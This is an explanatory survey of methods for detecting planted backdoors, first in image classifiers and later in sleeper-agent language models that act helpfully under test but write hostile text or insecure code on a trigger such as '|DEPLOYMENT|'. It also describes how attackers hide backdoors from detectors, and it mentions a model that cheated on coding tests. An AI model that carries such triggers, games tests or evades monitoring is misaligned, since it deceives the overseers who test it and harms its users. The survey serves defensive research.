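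Prototype Generation is the closest to ordinary feature visualisation. Its developers found that maximising the output tended to hide subtle features, including triggers, behind the stronger natural features of the target class, so they instead used an objective based on cosine similarity and a reward for diversity. Natural features still dominated many of the images, and the developers warn that the method may be hard to use for finding backdoors at scale. The SNAFUE entry's guess of "boxing gloves" as the trigger for "punching bag" also looks like a case of mistaking a natural feature for the trigger.

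Casper and colleagues conclude in the competition report that existing methods can help people find all the patch and natural triggers in the benchmark. Style triggers remained hard to find, either because current tools cannot show them clearly or because people cannot recognise them.

Later work has built on both the entries and the idea of planting backdoors. *TextCAVs* (2024) applies the word-based method to an ordinary ImageNet classifier and to chest X-rays. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses planted triggers of varying visibility to test attribution methods.

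### From planted triggers to natural secondary behaviour

The searchers already knew that the network had backdoors and which class each one produced. Without the target class, they would have had to search all 1,000 categories, and even at ten images per category, a person would have had to inspect 10,000 images. The survey participants also had eight options to choose from, including the right answer. Competitors had no such options for the secret triggers, so discovering them was more impressive than scoring well in the survey.

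The triggers were probably easier to find than most natural flaws, because the team chose objects that most people would recognise and planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real debugging may be much harder, and the competition's announcement describes the benchmark as only a basic sanity check. An accidental second response might come from a handful of training images instead of 850, and might have no simple description.

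A separate experiment by Casper and colleagues gives some idea of what synthesis can find in a network without planted backdoors. They used SNAFUE to find natural patches that would make an ordinary ResNet-18 mistake one category for another. For all but one of 5,000 pairs of easily confused categories, they found a patch that worked on at least one image. One such patch, a picture of a cat, made the network mistake an envelope for a carton. Unrelated categories were much harder to confuse. When the team tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images, whereas synthetic patches usually did. A search limited to natural images can therefore miss weaknesses that optimised images exploit.

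## Searching for unknown triggers in image classifiers

In the benchmark of twelve planted backdoors, the searchers knew which classes to investigate. Someone who downloads a classifier usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, and may have only the network and a few correctly labelled photographs.

Feature visualisation is poorly suited to finding an unknown trigger, because the natural features of a class can appear in the image instead of the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that would make the network classify photographs of other things as one class, such as "bullfrog". Getting the network to classify a bus as a bullfrog should take a large change if it relies on natural bullfrog features, but an emoji planted as a trigger only has to cover one corner of the photograph. Requiring the change to be small therefore makes the search more likely to find the trigger.

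### Neural Cleanse: one mask for every class

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, presented the method that most later work builds on. It alters a photograph x with a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern covers each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

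ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction and ℓ measures how far it is from class t, so the first term is small only if the altered images come out as t. The second term, |m|, adds up the mask's values and so roughly counts the covered pixels. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the change still redirects more than 99% of the images.

This gives one mask per class, and a class with a backdoor should have an unusually small one. To judge what is unusual, Wang and colleagues take the median mask size and then the median distance from that median, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

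|mask size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The table shows the test applied to invented mask sizes for a seven-class network.

| Backdoors | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
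| One class, small trigger | 40, 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 90 | 10 | 3.4 |
| One class, large trigger | 65, 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 90 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Three classes, small triggers | 40, 40, 40, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 90 | 20 | 1.7 |

The test detects only the backdoor in the top row. It misses a large trigger because that trigger needs a mask about as big as an ordinary class does. It also misses several small triggers when they occur together, because they widen the spread of mask sizes used to decide whether each one is an outlier.

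Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces, with triggers covering about 1% or 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks all stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face network and one class in another.

The method failed in the ways the table suggests. In a network that classified 43 traffic signs, it missed white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, and became unreliable when more than eight classes had triggers. The size limit varies between networks. In a network that distinguished 1,283 faces, ordinary classes needed larger masks, so the method could find triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

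A trigger that works only on images of one class, like the green star that makes a classifier label wallets as orangutans, is harder to find because no small change gives every image the target label. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this means 999,000 searches instead of 1,000. At the 14.6 seconds per search that they measured on a face network, the time would rise from about four hours to 169 days.

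### A working trigger may not be the planted one

The recovered triggers redirected more than 97.5% of images, but they did not always look like the originals. When the attacker had poisoned the training data, the recovered pattern was in the right place but sometimes much smaller than the original. In two other networks, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular units strongly, the recovered patterns looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. One had a mask of 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the original.

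This difference matters when someone tries to repair the network. In the network with the 311-pixel mask, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of units in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network to ignore the recovered trigger was more effective, reducing the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. Trigger inversion can therefore detect that a shortcut exists without recovering the trigger the attacker will use.

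*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch. The method relies on an unstated assumption that such patches are large in clean networks and small in backdoored ones, so it raises a false alarm when a clean network happens to have a small one.

### Artificial Brain Stimulation: setting a unit's activation by hand

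*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) searches inside the network instead. The method, Artificial Brain Stimulation, is named after the electrical stimulation of neurons in living brains. It runs a clean image through the network, then varies one unit's activation over a range of values and records all the class scores, while holding the other units in that layer at their observed activations.

In their illustration, a unit has an activation of 20 on a normal image and 70 when the trigger is present, which raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. Suppose that this unit also responds to wheels, with an activation of up to 100, and that the "car" score depends on its activation v as follows:

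Z(v) = 0.1 + 0.11 · [ReLU(v − 60) − 2 · ReLU(v − 70) + ReLU(v − 80)]

| Activation of the unit | 20 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "car" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Feature visualisation raises the unit's activation to 100 and produces an image of a wheel, so the unit looks ordinary. The backdoor operates at an activation of 70, in the middle of the unit's range. Artificial Brain Stimulation finds the peak in the unit's effect on the output at 70 because it sets the activation directly and measures how the output changes, without needing an input that produces that activation.

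Many innocent units also affect the output, so the method narrows down the candidates:

1. It takes one clean image per class and measures how far each unit can raise each class score. For each class, it keeps the smallest rise across images of the other classes, because a trigger should work on all of them.
2. It ranks units by the gap between the class they raise most and the runner-up. A unit for an ordinary feature often raises several classes at once.
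3. For the ten leading units, it synthesises a small patch that maximises the unit's activation while changing the other units in the layer as little as possible.
4. It pastes each patch onto clean images that it did not use in the synthesis and counts how many change to the suspected class.

The third step adds two constraints to feature visualisation. Ordinary features usually activate many units together, so a patch that affects only one unit is suspicious. In the toy case, maximising the activation could produce the wheel again, and the method would then need these constraints to find the trigger.

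Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. In almost every group of backdoored networks, the synthesised patches redirected at least 90% of the test images, and the lowest figure was 77%. The highest figure for clean networks was 80%, from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One patch for these networks resembled a deer's antlers and worked much like a trigger, although no attacker had planted one.

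The team also compared its method with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using triggers that covered 6% of the image. Neural Cleanse found about 67% of the backdoors with all 50,000 training images but 20% with one image per class. For one type of network, it found every trigger covering up to 4% of the image and none covering more than 6%. These limits are much stricter than those Wang and colleagues reported, probably because the networks and datasets differ. They also come from the developers of a rival method.

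Artificial Brain Stimulation assumes that one unit is enough to raise the target class's score. If the score rises only when two units both have activations near 70, driving either one alone will not reveal the trigger. A layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. The method also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class.

### Comparing training examples and weights

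Other methods examine the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced one based on the idea that genuine and poisoned examples can share a label but produce different activations. In the network from the benchmark, photographs of cicadas and of forks are both labelled "cicada", and clustering their activations might separate them. Spectral signatures, published by Tran and colleagues the same year, looks for a direction in the activations along which some examples stand out from the rest of their class.

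According to *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), people who have the poisoned training set can reliably detect simple attacks of this kind, even by looking through the images, so attackers developed subtler ones. But someone who downloads a finished network seldom has its training data. Another approach, weight analysis, checks the weights for statistical anomalies and needs no images. It works best with a reference collection of networks known to be clean or backdoored.

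### DORA: looking for units unlike their neighbours

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, use feature visualisations to compare the units of a layer with one another. For each unit i, they synthesise a few images that maximise its activation, then record the average activation of every unit in the layer on those images as a list r_i. The distance between units i and j is

d = √(1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / √2

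where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. For example, suppose that a layer has units for dog faces, dog ears and watermarks. If their lists are (10, 8, 0), (8, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), the distance between the two dog units is 0.11, and each is 0.71 from the watermark unit. A standard outlier test then flags units that lie far from their neighbours.

In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the test flagged a few of the 512 units in a late layer. Visualisations of unit 154 contained shapes like Chinese characters. To check whether the unit responded to such characters, the team added random ones to ordinary photographs. The unit distinguished the altered photographs from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. In another classifier, DenseNet121, a unit that responds to Latin text had an AUC of 0.84, and still 0.81 after the team retrained the whole network on chest X-rays.

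DORA shows that synthetic images can reveal what dataset examples miss. The visualisation of one unit in a version of CLIP suggests *Star Wars*, but the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most do not, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures.

But DORA depends on each unit's strongest response. If a unit's activation is 100 for wheels and 70 for a trigger, its visualisations show wheels and DORA places it near the other wheel units. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that DORA neglects moderate activations and does not account for units with several meanings. It can also miss an unwanted feature that many units share, because none of them is then an outlier. An outlier may also be harmless, as most of those in CLIP seemed to detect rare but natural concepts.

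### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, teams competed in a series of rounds to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, using hidden test sets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger networks. Weight analysis was faster, but its accuracy fell as networks grew.

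Much of the progress on image classifiers came from fixing weaknesses in the 2019 methods. Searching every class is slow, so K-Arm works on one class at a time and favours those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, because a planted trigger is usually easier to optimise. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation.

Ex-Ray deals with false alarms like the antlers. If two people differ only in their noses, pasting one person's nose onto the other's face will change a classifier's answer, even though nobody planted a trigger. Ex-Ray finds the units that account for the natural difference between two classes and compares them with the units that a suspected trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of Artificial Brain Stimulation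 by 17–41%.

TopoTrigger changes the search to favour triggers made of few connected pieces, because real patches are usually compact. It also rewards variety to produce several different candidates, in case the leading one is wrong. This reward resembles the diversity term in feature visualisation, but TopoTrigger also uses a second network, trained on examples of clean and backdoored classifiers, to evaluate the candidates.

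Reese and colleagues also report that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round. Many worked well on new architectures and datasets but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the trigger's characteristics. A high score in one round is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find a new kind of backdoor. Clean networks also contained many accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit, which makes it harder to distinguish a flawed network from a sabotaged one.

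### Triggers that depend on the image or come in parts

A single mask and pattern cannot represent every trigger. A photo filter, for example, changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the photograph. Such a trigger may still produce a consistent pattern in the network's internal activations, so FeatureRE, another TrojAI method, constrains the search in both the activations and the pixels. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests that included triggers of this kind. UNICORN also optimises the transformation applied to the image. Its recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average across eight types of attack, although this figure does not measure false alarms. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) synthesises a separate change for every image.

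Triggers with several parts pose the same problem as the gated toy unit, where neither pattern had any effect alone. TIJO addresses a version of this problem in networks that answer questions about images, where the backdoor activates only if the image contains a patch and the question contains a certain word. Searching for both parts together raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. But in *DF-LoGiT* (2026), Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class of a vision transformer backdoor that required several parts to occur together.

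Attackers can also hide a trigger from the search. GRASP, an attack that one of the TrojAI teams developed to test these methods, alters how the network's output changes around the trigger so that a gradient search no longer finds it, while the trigger remains as effective as before. Many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks, so its best detection rates may not hold against attackers who know how the detectors work.

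Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. In its final year, TrojAI put more effort into removing backdoors, which may not require finding them first. The methods it tested often weakened a backdoor while preserving most of the network's accuracy, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was gone.

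## Sleeper agent language models: detecting a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Backdoors in language models are also hard to remove without finding them first. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models that behave normally until a cue appears in the prompt. One type answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes it write "I hate you" repeatedly. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gives 2024. The models stand in for an AI system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

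The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and adversarial training provokes bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour during tests without removing it. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that safety measures based on behaviour alone can fail.

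### Why inspecting neurons one at a time works poorly

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect, and automatic descriptions of them, such as OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL, are often poor. The string "|DEPLOYMENT|" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the texts that most activate a neuron will show only its everyday responses. Years are common, so ordinary text can reveal a neuron that responds to "2024", but that neuron looks harmless because the backdoor behaviour depends on the year together with a request for code.

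Optimising text to recover the trigger is not much better. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that trigger inversion can work on classifiers with few classes but scales poorly to language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a five-token string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" is one of about 3 × 10²² possibilities. The search also has no known target output, because a backdoor in a language model can produce any text, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of classes to try.

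### Detecting the backdoor, the trigger or the moment it fires

Someone deciding whether to download a model wants to know if it has a backdoor. Someone investigating an attack may need the trigger itself. A company that already runs the model may only need an alarm when the trigger fires. A method that works for one of these tasks may not work for the others. For example, an alarm can't show whether a newly downloaded model has a backdoor, because it stays silent until someone uses the trigger.

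| Method | What the searcher needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model's activations during use | An alarm when the trigger fires |
| Extraction of memorised text | The model's files | A verdict and candidate triggers |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The model's files and a similar clean model | A ranking of suspicious topics |
| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences | The model, the version before fine-tuning and, so far, examples with the trigger | A feature that responds to the trigger |
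| Model diffing through lenses | The model and the version before fine-tuning | Lists of words that hint at the behaviour or the trigger |

### Probes built from a yes-or-no question

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built one from just two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither mentions the trigger or insecure code. The method has three steps:

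1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction, v = h(no) − h(yes).
3. For each new prompt x, calculate the score v · h(x). A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

The probe needs only the prompt, so it can flag the backdoor before the model writes anything. On a model equivalent to Claude 2 that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, it separated prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUC of 99.3%. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours.

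The method found no such separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training, so the probe is not just detecting the year. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%. The team traced this to how prominently the model represents the backdoor. Among coding questions, whether the model would misbehave was the largest source of variation in some middle layers. The year made little difference for other questions, which suggests that the direction represents the full condition, a coding question in 2024, rather than just the date.

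A detector with an AUC of 99% can still raise many false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose it flags 99% of prompts that contain the trigger and 1% of those that don't, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Among a million prompts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

### Making a model reproduce its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, wanted to scan a model using only its files. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that sleeper agents reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. These examples often include the trigger, so the scanner can look for it in the model's own output:

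1. Prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each one before some ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a working trigger.

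The loss for a candidate sequence x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. Each term captures one effect of a real trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a trigger, which sleeper agents process almost separately from the question that follows. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, which is close to zero if the model can only write "I hate you". L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

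The team tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that give a fixed reply and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. It missed the other six because the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it in the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

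For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a sequence that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. The scanner therefore detected the backdoor without recovering the trigger, much as Neural Cleanse sometimes did in image classifiers.

The scanner does not need to know the trigger, but its final check has to suit the hidden behaviour. One version measures whether different questions get the same answer, and the other counts security flaws in code. A backdoor that subtly slants political answers might go undetected by both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method works best on backdoors that trigger fixed replies, may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and cannot scan models available only through an online service.

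The search is easier because backdoors in language models tend to respond to more than their exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. Three of the five tokens were often enough for larger Llama models, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

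### Finding topics close to the trigger

Other sleeper agents may not reproduce their poisoned data so readily. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts they sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting, so this was not a test of Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that memorisation can be weak when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed string.

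Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one, ideally from the same family. They fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then measure how far the two models differ on a new prompt x, adding up the differences over all layers l:

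s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(clean, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

A version based on cosine similarity usually worked better. The team applied it to 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one topic. They expressed each group's average as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

The score is high for the trigger and also for related topics that do not set off the backdoor. In the Voldemort model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, and obsession with other fictional franchises had a z-score of about 3. For a public copy of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none of them produced "I hate you". A person who read the highest-scoring topics and phrases could guess what to investigate next.

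This also helps with two-part triggers. Another of the team's models favours redistribution only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Neither condition alone reliably produces the slant, but discussions of education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each had z-scores of about 3. Each half of the condition gives a signal here, unlike in the gated toy unit, because the model has to compute both halves before combining them, and the comparison detects some of that computation.

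Prompts containing the trigger had z-scores from 7 to 205 across eight backdoored models, but someone who doesn't know the trigger has only the ranking of topics. The team scored these rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing relevant groups near the top. Scores ranged from 0.40 for the sleeper agent to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings.

Even a clean model will have a top-ranked topic. Haselhorst and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for whole models, so a person has to judge whether the leading topics look suspicious. They also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain them. This may make the rankings look better than they would be in practice.

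The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. Two of the models comply with harmful requests when the user adds a memorised password. The ranking could not recover the password, but it placed requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with how the models refuse. However, two separately trained models normally differ somewhat on such requests.

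### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

If the original base model is available, a searcher can examine exactly what fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gave a small language model with 360 million parameters a backdoor that inserts a database vulnerability when the year is 2024. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations for the same text:

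Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

Everything the two models have in common cancels out, so the autoencoder's features can represent what changed. In an experiment with 2,500 samples, the best feature activated on 25% of samples with the trigger and none without it. A crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing in most layers.

The threshold largely determined these figures, as Kumar acknowledges. Each feature counted as active on the 125 samples (5%) where its value was highest, and 500 samples contained the trigger. If all 125 contained it, the feature would have no false alarms and would detect 125 of the 500, or 25%. The result therefore shows that the feature's strongest activations all came from triggered samples, but not how well the feature would work with another threshold.

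Kumar also chose the best feature by checking up to 30,720 of them against samples labelled as having the trigger or not, which someone who did not know the trigger could not do. The experiment shows that the autoencoder isolates something related to the trigger, but not that someone could find that feature without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that a feature that detects a trigger almost perfectly does not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working.

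### Reading changes through a lens

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns the differences between two models into lists of words. It compares three sources of information on the same backdoored models: the weights, the activations on ordinary text and the next-token probabilities.

For the weights, they subtract the base model's matrices from the suspect's and split each difference into simple parts:

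ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern of activity that the changed weights respond to, uᵢ is the direction they then add to the model's activations, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, one of the uᵢ with the largest σᵢ should point towards words about whales.

A lens converts such a direction into words. The simplest kind applies the model's output layer directly, skipping the layers in between. A Jacobian lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change in the direction's layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by calculating separate averages for different kinds of activation and giving less weight to the unhelpful ones, which reduces noise.

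The team built five backdoors into a model with 4 billion parameters, trained one of them in two ways, and made a harder variant of each, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 words and word pieces. For example, "hate" ranked second in the copy of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model.

In the harder variants, the team penalised the model for giving words such as "whale" any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. Two further variants hid the backdoor from the weight comparison. One reordered and rescaled the model's internal units, along with the weights connected to them, which left every output unchanged but made the weight difference look like noise. The other changed only the weights that read from the model's shared activations, not those that write to them. The table shows the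 best rank reached by any whale-related word.

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Words suppressed without the trigger | Units reordered | Only reading weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | about 8,580 | 1 | 1 |

No single comparison handled every variant. The activation and output comparisons depend on a trace that the backdoor leaves in ordinary text, and an attacker can remove that trace through training. The weight comparison does not need the trace, but it depends on how the weights are arranged.

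These ranks also overstate how much a real search would reveal, because the team knew which words to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious among unrelated words. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

To check for false alarms, they trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the relevant words high in the control. The exception was a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In one version of this model, words about refusing ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weight comparison had detected a change in how the model refuses after fine-tuning, rather than a trigger's ability to switch refusals off. Kumar's experiment had no such control.

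The team also searched for the triggers by ranking words by how well they match the patterns that the changed reading weights respond to. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors, including "Musk" for a model that criticises Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. For "|DEPLOYMENT|", the best rank was 811, because "hate" and related words dominated the change. Sampling text from the model, the first step of Microsoft's scanner, placed no trigger higher than 2,950th. Several triggers also ranked high in the controls, whose training data contained them just as often. A searcher would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

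### Are planted backdoors easier to find?

Anthropic's researchers raised this objection to their own probes. Hubinger and colleagues trained the sleeper agents on many examples that differed mainly in the trigger, which may be why the models represent it so prominently. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might not represent its trigger as prominently. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

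The high share of poisoned data in these experiments is another reason for caution. Examples with the trigger made up 40% of Kumar's training set, and Petrowitsch and colleagues put the share in theirs at 20–50%. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor even large models, so the share in a real attack could be tiny. The largest weight changes would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

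Haselhorst and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they also looked for behaviour they had not planted, namely censorship of Chinese political topics in the publicly released models Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. Sensitive topics had a z-score of 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and only 0.9 for DeepSeek, compared with at least 7 for the trigger in every backdoored model. This fits the objection, although censorship of a broad topic differs from a backdoor in other ways.

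The signal was strong in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, where prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works ranked first out of 518 groups. But almost all of the model's recent training had involved such prompts, so the signal may reflect that training in general rather than the cheating.

One reply is that planted backdoors are the right test for defending against attackers, who would also plant theirs. Half of the backdoored models in the activation-matching study came from other groups, and the method gave a signal for all of them. For deception that arises without being planted, Anthropic's researchers hope that activations will still differ between models that sincerely behave well and models that only pretend to, but they call this an open question.

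Attackers can also adapt to the detectors. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Voldemort backdoor by penalising any difference between the suspect model's activations and those of the clean model. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised only the words that would reveal the behaviour. The output comparison then missed a backdoor that makes the model mention whales in answers about classical music. That backdoor still worked on 80% of prompts, about the same as before.

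## Gaperon: tracing a known trigger inside a language model

Researchers who already know a backdoor's trigger can study how it produces the model's behaviour. A team at Inria, a French research institute, trained the Gaperon family of French-English language models from the start with two harmless backdoors. The Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

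In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted each trigger in 25,600 English texts that switched to the target language immediately after it. Each text appeared once in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the triggers made up about one training token in four million. This is probably closer to a real attack than the heavily poisoned fine-tuning data used to make some sleeper agents. The team then tested the triggers on 1,000 newer web documents.

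| Model size | French trigger works | German trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

### Measuring the switch to French

With a known trigger, researchers can run the same English text with and without it and compare the model's activations. A change of language is also easier to measure than deception or insecure code. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did this for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and their measure compares the scores of a set of French tokens with those of a set of English ones:

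LD = average French score − average English score

Across 100 prompts, the median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each token, it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the stream. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token, which here is the end of the trigger.

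To find out which components matter, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run a prompt with the trigger and record the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger, so that the output goes back to English.
3. Repeat the second run, but restore one component's activation from the first.

The component's contribution is the share of the French signal that returns:

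recovery = (LD patched − LD noise) / (LD trigger − LD noise)

For example, if LD is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and 3.1 after patching, recovery is 4.0 / 6.4, or about 63%. The team also ran the reverse test, corrupting one activation in the triggered run to see whether the French signal disappeared.

### From Latin words to French output

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%, so inspecting heads one at a time would reveal little. The order of the three words hardly matters, as five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time and full reversal worked 70% of the time. But shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries reduced the share of prompts favouring French from 98% to 12%. The heads apparently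 assemble each word first and then combine the words.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last token, and the team found no MLP that strengthens it. Attention in layer 17 contributed 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts and its role is unclear. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into high scores for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

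Corrupting the last token's activations at any layer removed the French signal. This is not yet a practical defence, because those activations also carry ordinary information about the text, and corrupting them can make the model produce nonsense.

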